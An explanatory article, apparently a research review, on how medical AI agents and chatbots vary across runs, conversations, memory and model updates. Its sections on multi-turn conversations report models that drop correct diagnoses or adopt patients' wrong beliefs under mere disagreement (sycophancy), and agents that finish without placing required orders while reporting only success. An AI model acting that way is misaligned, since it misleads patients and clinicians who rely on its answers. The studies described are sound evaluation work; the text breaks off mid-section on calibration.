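An agent with access to a hospital's record system can order tests and drugs itself, so if its actions vary between runs, the patient's care can vary too. MedAgentBench, a widely used test of such agents, has 300 tasks on a simulated record system that uses FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. The agent uses separate types of request to read the record and write to it, then declares that it has finished. Five of the ten task families may require writing to the record. One asks the agent to record a measurement and another to place a referral.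 In the other three, the correct action depends on a laboratory result. For example, the agent should order magnesium only if the patient's latest level is recent and low.

The benchmark scores a single attempt at each task. When the agent places an order, the benchmark checks that the order's text has a readable format and tells the agent that the order succeeded, but does not carry it out. This avoids having to restart the record system, which takes about 90 seconds.

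In September 2026, *Same Patient, Different Order* took ten tasks from each of the five writing families and ran each task five times with the same input. It used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. It compared the agent's orders as well as its scores. In the table, "orders" include recorded measurements.

| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
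|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order on at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Of these, tasks with different orders between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Tasks with an order on some runs only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Tasks with a different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pairs of runs with different orders | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |
| Runs that passed | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

At temperature 0.7, Llama's orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks for which it ordered anything. None of these differences was only in wording or timestamps. In one task, Llama had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. On one run it entered both numbers under the code for the upper value. On another it entered 118 under the code for the lower value, and on a third it correctly entered 77 there but left out the 118. In a magnesium task, it ordered a gram of the drug on one run and filed a measurement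 instead of an order on another.

On 26 tasks, Llama placed an order in some runs but not in others. Of the 130 runs of these tasks, 72 ended without an order. In 61 of those, the agent only reported that it had finished, so a clinician would have seen nothing to suggest that an order was missing. Some of these runs may have been right to order nothing, because three of the task families call for an order only under certain conditions. In that case, the runs of the same task that did place one were wrong.

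Other orders went to the wrong address. When the study sent the same order to two addresses that the agents had used, the record system accepted one and rejected the other. The benchmark reports success in both cases, so the agent cannot discover the mistake and try again.

Most of this variation did not appear in the scores. On 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures even though the orders differed. The same was true of all ten tasks on which Qwen's orders differed at temperature 0.7. A hospital would need to know how the agent failed, because a missing referral and a wrong dose call for different safeguards.

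These rates should not be applied to current products. The study tested only small models, compressed to four bits per parameter so that they would run on a consumer graphics card. It used the original version of MedAgentBench, in which the agent has to write each request by hand. A newer version provides tools for this, which should prevent many of the formatting and address errors. GPT-4.1 reached 91% with that version. The study shows that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways. It does not show that successful agents are inconsistent, because whenever an agent passed a task on every run, the substance of its order stayed the same.

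Compression does not seem to be the main cause. When the study ran Qwen again at eight bits per parameter, the same ten tasks still produced different orders across runs, but the errors changed. The runs no longer differed in which address they used, but all ten tasks now had runs that left out the order, up from four tasks.

### What makes some tasks more stable than others

In these trials, models are most consistent when choosing from a short list of options, provided the question and format stay the same. They are clearly less consistent when compiling lists from patient records, even with a frontier model. Orders placed by small agents at temperature 0.7 are the least consistent. The stability of full consultations, and of the orders frontier models place during them, is unknown because only the totals are available.

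Three explanations seem plausible, though the evidence for each is uneven: small models are less stable, open-ended answers can vary in more ways, and long tasks offer more chances to diverge.

Wu and colleagues found that most of the variation in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers was present even when the model answered in a single step. They gave it the same questions with evidence already selected, which required only one step, and with the full search over several rounds. With selected evidence, its answers changed between runs on 25.1% of the text questions and 58.4% of the X-ray questions. With the full search, these shares rose to 29.2% and 70.3%, though some of the changes on the X-ray questions were only in wording. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, the small agents' runs also tended to diverge at the start rather than drift apart. At temperature 0.7, Llama's runs already differed at the first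 action on all 50 tasks.

Open-ended output has a larger effect on consistency, but some of the variation is harmless. The five answers differed on about 70% of the X-ray questions, while the scores differed on only about 30%, which gives a rough idea of how much variation doesn't affect the score. Free text also makes the measurement less reliable, as the triage results show, because two graders can read the same advice differently.

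The effect of model size is the hardest to isolate. Among the Llama models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested, the 70-billion-parameter version answered general knowledge questions far more consistently than the 8-billion-parameter one. But Kev 4B was almost perfectly consistent on the medical exam. Qwen3-4B also placed orders more consistently than the larger Llama-3.1-8B, although the study did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. None of the studies of records, consultations or orders compared a small and a large model from the same family under the same conditions, so how much of the variation comes from size is unknown.

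The specific task can matter more than any of these. On each of the ten tasks that involved recording a measurement, Qwen3-4B filed identical entries on all five runs at both temperatures and passed every time. At temperature 0.05, Llama-3.1-8B also filed identical entries on every run of each task, but it failed every time.

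## How answers change during a conversation

The runs in those trials were independent, so a mistake on one run could not affect the next. In a conversation, an early mistake can affect later answers because the prompt includes the earlier turns. If a chatbot tells a breathless patient at the first turn that the cause is probably anxiety, that sentence is still in the prompt when the patient mentions a swollen leg at the fifth. The prompt also includes the patient's reactions, and "are you sure?" can change the next answer even though it contains no medical information.

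Testers cannot judge a chatbot only by counting how often it changes its answer, because good doctors change their minds too. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has a fever, a cough and some trouble breathing. It replies that she probably has a chest infection and should see a doctor that day. She adds that her left calf has been swollen and painful since a long flight last week. The chatbot now tells her to go to the emergency department, because a clot may have traveled from her leg to her lung. She replies that she is sure it's only a pulled muscle. The chatbot agrees that this is more likely and goes back to recommending an appointment that day.

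The first change was justified because a swollen calf after a flight is evidence of a clot. The second was unjustified because she offered only an opinion, and her calf was still swollen. Counting every change as a fault gives two faults here, while comparing only the first and last recommendations gives none.

A useful test controls what the user adds and counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. Checking only whether the new answer is correct is not enough, because a model that always adopts the user's latest suggestion will be right whenever the user is. A model can also be right to change its answer when the user adds no new facts, since a second look at the same facts sometimes exposes a mistake.

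### When the patient adds facts

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, split 1,035 cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. The models saw the question and answer options first and were told not to answer until they had enough information. On the 600 US licensing cases, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time and its last answer 94.8%, almost the same as when it read the whole case at once (95.5%). It went from wrong to right in 20.0% of cases, or about 85% of those where its first answer was wrong (20.0 / 23.5), and from right to wrong in 1.7%, or about 2% of those where its first answer was right (1.7 / 76.5).

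Most of these changes were justified, and the main fault was answering too soon. More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. When the researchers moved laboratory results near the start, GPT-5-mini answered as soon as it received them 75% of the time. A patient who stops reading after the first answer gets the less accurate one.

An early answer can also reduce the effect of facts that arrive later. Med42-v2-70B, an older medical model, nearly always answered before it had seen any of the case. Once it had all the facts, it was right on 68.3% of the licensing cases. When it received the same facts in the same order but the question came last, so that it had not already answered, it was right on 79.0%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was almost the same either way (94.8% and 95.0%).

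Real patients add facts during a conversation, but they also ask new questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 238 threads from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. The models answered each patient's questions in order, and GPT-4o scored their answers against the physicians'. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. After a wrong answer, its next answer was wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a fully correct one.

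Several errors in a row can occur because one mistake causes the next or because the case is hard. To test whether the models' own mistakes caused the decline, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with physicians' answers. If they had, scores should have recovered. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, to 50.0, and two other models also did worse. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, by 3.6 points. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the decline is mostly due to follow-up questions being harder. However, physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so the swap also removed a lot of detail that GPT-5 could have built on.

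### When the patient only disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that developers train chat models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer being agreed with, agreement earns a higher score whether or not the user is right. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found these second models do reward agreement.

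In an experiment published in October 2026, nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases. Another language model played a patient who repeated a mistaken belief for three turns without adding any symptoms. When the belief was a plausible wrong diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. The average for all nine models was 32.1%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted the belief and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 2.8% of conversations. Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, adopted it in half.

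When a patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, more often than they did for most of the patients who argued for a specific alternative. Manoranjan and colleagues conclude that the models were responding to the disagreement rather than to what the patient believed.

Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with disagreement. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations about a plausible wrong diagnosis, but it also dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most confident when the patient asked only a neutral follow-up question. Other changes presumably replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. The loss of accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm. On the licensing cases, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points for both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.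 Both are free-tier models and ran with their reasoning modes off, so their makers' strongest models may do better.

Rates of sycophancy also vary widely between tests. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports it in 6.99% of answers in multi-turn conversations and 2.53% in single-turn ones. One of the five models tested, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both.

### Holding a right answer and accepting a better one

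When a user suggests an alternative, a model needs conviction to keep a right answer if the suggestion is wrong, and flexibility to switch if the suggestion is better. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 17 models. Fifteen were open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

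To test conviction, the researchers first asked each model to choose between the right answer and one wrong option. They then suggested the other wrong options one at a time, each time asking the model to keep its answer or switch. A model succeeded only if it chose correctly at every turn. In a second version, they removed the right answer, so the model had to choose "None of the above" and keep it. To test flexibility, they took cases in which the model had chosen "None of the above" and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. The table shows results, in percent, for six models on US licensing questions.

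| Model | Right, all options at once | Right, options one at a time | Kept "None" to the end | Accepted a right suggestion | Accepted a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 93.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 41.0 | 92.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 33.8 | 85.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 73.6 | 56.3 | 32.7 | 91.8 | 38.5 |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 70.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 |
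| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 28.6 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 49.7 | 47.1 |

Guo and colleagues call the drop from the first column to the second the conversation tax. It averaged 16.4 points over all 17 models, but less than 8 points when three Qwen 3 models are excluded. Those three, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all finished at about 6%, whether they had to keep the right answer or "None of the above". A coin toss at each of four turns would give 6.25%. On the other two question sets they finished at 12% to 14%, close to the 12.5% that three coin tosses would give. A fault in how the software presented the choice or read the replies could produce this pattern as easily as pressure from the user.

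Size alone does not prevent these losses. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters lost 17 points, while Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion lost less than 2. GPT-5.2 lost almost nothing on these questions and clearly distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. It did worse on difficult published cases from the *JAMA* journals, where it accepted 20.1% of wrong suggestions and kept "None of the above" as its answer until the end of the conversation in only 49.0% of cases.

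The paper also reports drops in each model's ability to keep "None of the above" as its answer, such as 21 points for GPT-5.2. These drops are unreliable because the table's starting figures match the accuracy figures from the test that included the right answer. Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains much of the switching, but they tested only finished chat models, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of that training from other causes.

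### Misleading information after the first answer

A model may resist a misleading remark in the first message but not the same kind of remark later in the conversation. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls resistance in the first message shallow robustness and resistance in later messages deep robustness. The researchers tested five models at temperature 0 with MedQA-Followup, using 1,273 medical licensing questions.

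Claude Sonnet 4 started at 91.2% accuracy. It averaged 89.3% when the question included a wrong suggestion, and 48.6% when a wrong suggestion came after it had answered, for example as a senior clinician's opinion. GPT-4.1 barely changed, averaging 92.1% and 89.5% respectively. The early and late suggestions were worded differently, so timing may not explain the whole difference for Claude Sonnet 4.

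The largest losses in accuracy came from a follow-up that did not name an answer. It began "I found this relevant information" and continued with a passage that was meant to be medically accurate but supported a wrong option. The model then had to reconsider, and accuracy fell to 13.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 47.8% for GPT-4.1. Manczak and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 93.9% to 25.5% under the same condition on a later set of 1,050 questions. This weakness could affect products that use retrieval even if no user argues with the model.

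However, the researchers did not put these passages in the first message, so the result does not show that they do more harm later in a conversation. The passages also always supported a wrong answer, so a model that ignored everything after its first reply would have kept its full score. Such a model would also miss relevant new information, such as the swollen calf. MedQA-Followup measures how firmly a model keeps its first answer, and its scores need a matching test in which the later information is right.

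### Patients who contradict themselves

Patients also make mistakes without trying to persuade anyone. For *Beyond Idealized Patients*, Li, Jie and colleagues (2026) collected 692 real or role-played consultations in English and Chinese. In each one, the patient contradicted themselves, stated a medical falsehood, proposed their own diagnosis or resisted care. Eleven models wrote the doctor's next reply.

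The models failed in 189 of about 7,600 replies, or 2.5%, and GPT-5 failed only twice. Contradictions caused 100 of the failures, although they occurred in 91 of the 692 consultations. In one of these consultations, a parent said that a baby had started on millet porridge, then said the baby had not eaten any new foods. A reply failed if it relied on either statement without resolving the conflict. GPT-4o screened the replies, and people checked only those it flagged, so the true number of failures may be higher.

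Li and colleagues continued each of the 189 failed conversations with a simulated patient, and the models corrected these early mistakes in only four. Like many real patients, the simulated patient had no particular reason to raise the problem again.

A separate test used 50 abnormal measurements that the patient did not recognize as abnormal, such as a very high blood sugar described as "under control". GPT-4o-mini failed to challenge the patient in 30 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in nine and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two.

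Telling a model which mistakes to avoid reduced its failures but also led it to make unnecessary corrections. By GPT-4o's count, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures in the main test fell from 14 to 5. In 352 consultations where the patient had said nothing wrong, its unnecessary corrections rose from 0 to 23. A test that included only mistaken patients would have shown the improvement but not the unnecessary corrections.

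### What carries over between visits

Some products keep notes about a patient and add the relevant ones to the prompt in later conversations. This saves the patient from mentioning an allergy each time, but it can also carry a mistake into those conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls it persistent sycophancy when an agent saves a claim it accepted from the user, then relies on it in a later chat without access to the original conversation.

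*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial memory systems with giving the model the full earlier conversation, in which a simulated user had expressed a misconception. On science and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the misconception 1.1% of the time with the full conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% of the time with the memory systems. The increase was far larger on moral dilemmas, from 5.7% to as much as 41.2%, but those figures do not describe medical use.

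The notes tended to keep what the user had said and leave out the assistant's correction. If the user had admitted the mistake, the problem mostly disappeared. With accurate notes, roughly 40% of initially wrong science and medical answers became right, and the full conversation worked about as well.

Outdated facts may be a bigger problem for patients than mistaken beliefs. In an example from *MedCache* (2026), three systems had to find a patient's most recent blood-clotting test result. The correct value was 38.6 seconds, but all three returned 102.8 seconds, which could make a clinician think the patient was at high risk of bleeding. Outdated evidence caused 54.9% of errors when the model had the long record itself, and 72.1% with Zep, one of the memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested. *MedGraph* (2026) also lists missing safety facts and facts about other people among the causes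 of wrong answers.

People often ask about their relatives' health from the same account they use for their own. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of consultations for 20 patients with chronic diseases, about 100 sessions each, then added about 200 sessions per patient on general health questions and family members' illnesses. With the added sessions, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 38.8% when the model received the long history directly, but only from 42.2% to 40.8% when a search by meaning selected the relevant parts.

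*BioMem* (November 2026) reports better results for full histories. On 325 medical questions, a model with the complete history did better than four memory systems, and its performance stayed fairly steady from 2 sessions to 238. The results may differ because *MedMemoryBench* deliberately added irrelevant sessions. If so, the full history is the better choice when one patient uses an account for one illness, but it loses its advantage when a whole family shares the account.

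## How answers change over weeks and model versions

A chatbot's answers can change between two visits even if it stores nothing from the first. A clinic that enters the same question with the same instructions in March and June may get answers that differ more than those from two runs on the same afternoon. Such a change in a deployed system's behavior or accuracy is called drift, whatever its cause.

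Drift has three main causes. The supplier may change the model or its surrounding setup, such as the servers or the hidden instructions. The hospital may change its own prompt or the documents that its product searches. Medical knowledge may also change while the model stays the same.

A hospital can often tell whether answers have become unreliable because of a supplier's change, its own change or a new guideline by asking the model the same test questions every week. If the supplier changed something, the answers shift and nothing in the hospital's records explains why. If the hospital made the change, its records show the date, and restoring the old prompt and documents should bring back the old answers. If a guideline changed, the answers stay the same, and the model's score reveals the problem only after someone updates the answer key.

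Stable answers are a fault when medical standards have changed. Doctors thought tight control of blood sugar helped critically ill patients until the NICE-SUGAR trial found in 2009 that it raised mortality. A model that kept recommending tight control would be perfectly stable over time but give dangerous advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite this reversal in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* as a reason why models need to unlearn old standards.

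A hospital's attempt to improve a model's answers can also make them less consistent. In the same experiments, adding current guideline excerpts to the prompt made Llama-3-8B follow current advice more often, but also contradict itself more often. Among pairs of conflicting recommendations where it endorsed at least one, it endorsed both in 70% of cases, up from 45% without the excerpts.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

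The best-known study of drift is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. If every change was to or from the right answer, 8.2% of all answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right.

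Some of those changes were probably random. On an opinion survey, two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed. The medical comparison has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 12.2% came from the update.

The result that drew the most attention was a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composites, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version labeled almost every number composite. It did not follow an instruction to work step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

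The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that the study had tested only primes. On such a test, a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "composite" would seem to have gotten much worse. They distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behavior, what it does with a particular prompt, and saw evidence only of changed behavior. A later version of the study included 500 composite numbers, and the figures above come from that balanced set. This addresses the objection about primes but not the broader one about capability, since a slightly different prompt might have made the June version show its work again.

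The objection is strongest for computer code. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed these marks, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70% over the same period, which suggests that the code itself had improved.

A change of format can still cause harm in a hospital. If the software around a model is built to read a single letter for the urgency level and receives a sentence instead, it may record nothing, even if the advice is good. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that after an update "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

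### Changes that suppliers do not announce

Dated versions let researchers see which model they are testing, but providers can also change a model without saying so. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes by sending the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each being one model offered by one provider. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. Because these vary slightly between identical requests, they compared the average over 24 hours with the average over the previous 24.

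The researchers found 37 suspected changes in more than four months of 2025, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. They asked four providers about some of the earlier changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

The method can detect a single step of extra training, so many of these changes may not have visibly affected medical answers. It also cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. But the results do show that the provider matters, because none of OpenAI's own 19 endpoints changed, including a dated version of GPT-4o, while Microsoft's Azure service had one suspected change on its GPT-4o endpoint.

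Hidden instructions can change too. xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with altered instructions three times in 2025. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Some model names are designed to point to different versions over time. When a supplier redirects one to a newer version, the customer's software keeps working without any sign of the switch. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. Over long conversations, the second test showed the opposite balance between harm and help from the first. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether such a change comes from the model or from the way the supplier runs it. It also gives an example of how suppliers can avoid silent version changes. The hosting company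 Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so customers can choose when to change.

### Did a dated version of GPT-4o change in June 2026?

A more serious claim is that results from a dated model version, which should never change, differed between May and June 2026. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used the August 6, 2024 version of GPT-4o as a judge. Another model answered questions in different styles, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers, and the answering model then used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how much the preferences learned on one kind of task affected what the model learned on another, where 0 means no effect. The average over eight repetitions was 1.18 in May, while all eight repetitions in June gave exactly 0.

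There are at least two plausible explanations besides a silent update, which Liu calls the only one. Both batches went through api2d, a third-party service that passes requests on, so the fault could be there rather than with OpenAI. The test program could also have stopped recording GPT-4o's verdicts. An exact zero in eight repetitions fits a recording failure better than it fits a new model, because even a judge that chose at random would have shifted the preferences slightly. In a separate analysis in the same paper, GPT-4o scored zero for both preference and accuracy, and Liu excluded those scores as a data artifact.

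On June 27, Liu repeated the test on the same dated version through a different service, and the effect was strong again, with no zeros in five repetitions. Liu concludes that the effect is real and that the earlier zeros came from a version change. But if OpenAI had changed the model behind the dated name, the second service should have used the changed model too, unless OpenAI reversed the change within weeks. The repeat therefore makes a fault at the first service more likely.

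The evidence that OpenAI updated the model without announcing it is weak. The report does support a narrower warning that results can depend on the route a request takes to the model. Asking OpenAI's own service the same questions in both months would have been a much better test. Chauvin and colleagues' findings don't settle the matter either, because their monitoring of this version ended in December 2025.

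### Medical questions repeated over days and months

Few medical studies have followed the same questions for long, and most of them report totals rather than individual answers.

In the shortest study, Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), writing in *AI in respiratory care*, asked six chatbots 90 questions about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease every day from December 4 to 10, 2025. None showed a daily trend. For example, ChatGPT-5 correctly answered between 54 and 58 of the 60 questions with a fixed answer each day.

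As with the simulated consultations, steady totals reveal little about individual answers, so ChatGPT-5's 25 errors over the week could be systematic or intermittent. A week is also too short to learn much about how model updates affect answers.

*Large language models for tympanostomy patient education* reports daily tests of three products' advice about ear tubes over 72 days in 2025. Agreement with the guideline stayed level for two Google products but fell by an estimated 5.8 percentage points for ChatGPT 4o. The statistical evidence for that fall is modest (P = 0.024), and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a value below 0.017. The study fitted a straight line to the results, which cannot show whether the decline was gradual or happened on one day, as would be expected from an update.

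In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) put 102 questions to ChatGPT-4 at the start of the study and again after 15 and 180 days. The change in its accuracy between day 15 and day 180 depended on the type of question: its score rose from 47 to 50 on the 51 true-or-false questions but fell from 47 to 43 on the 51 multiple-choice questions. Seven of the multiple-choice answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right.

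The study reports a kappa of only 0.18 for the multiple-choice questions. That figure overstates the instability because of the kappa paradox. Of the 51 answers, 41 were either right in both rounds or wrong in both.

The longest gap between tests was 11 months. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots 12 scenarios about thyroid nodules and thyroid cancer in April 2024 and again in March 2025. ChatGPT changed four answers, Copilot five and Gemini seven.

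Gemini's agreement with the guidelines rose from five scenarios to six. Two of its seven changes replaced one answer outside the guidelines with another, so three of the other five must have moved toward the guidelines and two away. The study reports that ChatGPT and Copilot each went from eight matches to ten, but also that each made three changes toward the guidelines and two away, which would be a gain of only one. The direction of their changes is therefore uncertain.

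The thyroid study does not report repeated runs on either date, so its results cannot separate the effect of model updates from chance. In the July 2026 test of questions about breathing, 6% to 15% of questions got clinically inconsistent answers ten days apart. At that rate, one or two of 12 answers would change without any long-term drift. The four to seven changes in the thyroid study are clearly more, but its scenarios were chosen because specialists disagree about them, so the answers may also vary more from run to run. A simpler explanation for Gemini's changes is that the first round used Gemini 1.0 Pro and the second used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

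### When the guideline changes and the model does not

Repeating old questions cannot reveal outdated advice unless the answer key is current. Researchers have therefore built tests around the changes themselves.

DriftMedQA, the benchmark by Wu, Xu and colleagues, starts from 195 recommendations in current guidelines on HIV and diabetes. The researchers paired each one with a contradictory version and presented it as outdated. A language model then turned every recommendation into 11 patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290, and seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each. The conflict ratio measures how often a model contradicts itself:

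conflict ratio = pairs where it endorsed both versions / pairs where it endorsed at least one

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Because it endorsed the other 60.5%, it must have endorsed both versions in at least half of the pairs. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated advice and had the lowest conflict ratio, 0.34.

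The researchers invented the "outdated" advice by altering current recommendations, for example changing an age limit from 60 to 70. A model may never have seen the altered version in training, so the test probably measures how readily models accept plausible false statements more than how well they discard outdated guidance.

A newer test, from *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), used 721 multiple-choice questions written from real revisions to published guidelines. The options were the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1%. Llama-3.1-8B chose the outdated advice 25.3% of the time.

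Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff date, when the model's training data ends. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in the training text because it has had less time to be cited. A hospital therefore cannot rely on the cutoff date to tell which guidelines a model has learned.

Supplying the new guideline helps, but the model still has to apply it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving each model both the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 graded whether each answer recognized the change, was clinically correct and included all the important parts of the revision.

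| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first and last columns, which is 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The middle column is a better guide to the danger, because about 22% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were incomplete but only about 8% were clinically wrong, so many of the incomplete answers left out something less serious. Even the weakest of these four models, Qwen3-4B, kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers, most often when the revision changed how strongly the guideline recommended something or which patients it covered.

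Tests become outdated as well. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that one lung cancer guideline goes through four to six versions a year. Only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions in an older benchmark still agreed with the guideline. Every model the researchers updated with newer knowledge scored lower on those questions than the original model. A hospital that reused such a test could reject an update because its correct answers did not match the outdated answer key. The thyroid study's answer key will also become outdated, since it rests partly on a 2015 American guideline that a 2025 edition has replaced.

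### One name for several models

Version changes also affect what doctors can learn from published research, because many studies report only a product's name. A review of language models in mental health care, discussed in an exchange in *JMIR AI* in October 2026, pooled four studies under "GPT-4" and four under "GPT-3.5".

Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, argued that "GPT-4" covered several versions with different behavior, so the pooled result matched no system that a clinician could use. Suppose one version detects 90% of patients with depression and another detects 70%. A clinic that relied on the 80% average but used the second version would miss more patients than it expected. The name "ChatGPT" is even less specific, since OpenAI has changed the model behind it. Zhang suggested using publication dates to rule out some versions, because a study published in September 2023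 cannot have used a model released that November.

Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, agree that the same label can refer to different models, but correct Zhang by noting that they had recorded versions and test dates wherever the original studies gave them. They describe the pooled figure as an average over closely related models and say they cannot tell from their data how much of the variation between studies comes from versions rather than from prompts, patients or tasks. They also say that the higher sensitivity they found for GPT-4 is not evidence that it is better than GPT-3.5.

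Zhang's concern is reasonable, but the letter supports it with the fall in prime-number accuracy, which is poor evidence about screening for depression. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *The Moving Target*, testing three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on truthfulness, bias and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance, and nearly half of the changes were declines. The models were small and open, the tests were nonmedical and partly modified, and each generation had its own version number. Still, the size of the changes suggests that a review should not treat a family of models as one intervention.

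Both sides of the exchange want future studies to follow TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline under which studies report each model's name, version and date. Researchers who test public chatbots cannot always do so. In the week-long study of respiratory questions, neither Grok nor Manus displayed a version, so anyone pooling that study later will be unable to tell which models produced their answers.

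## Why models give no dependable warning when they are wrong

A clinic could cope more easily with updates and outdated guidelines if a model warned it whenever an answer was unreliable. Many medical devices warn of at least some faults. A blood glucose meter shows an error code instead of a number when it receives too little blood, and an infusion pump sounds an alarm when its tube is blocked. A language model has no comparable sensor for a wrong diagnosis. It produces both right and wrong answers by drawing probable tokens, so both are equally fluent.

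A silent failure is an error with no warning that the user or the surrounding software could act on. Researchers have looked for warnings in a model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, the disagreement between its runs, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely the runs differ in meaning. These all measure some form of uncertainty, so they tend to fail when a model strongly favors a wrong answer.

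### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

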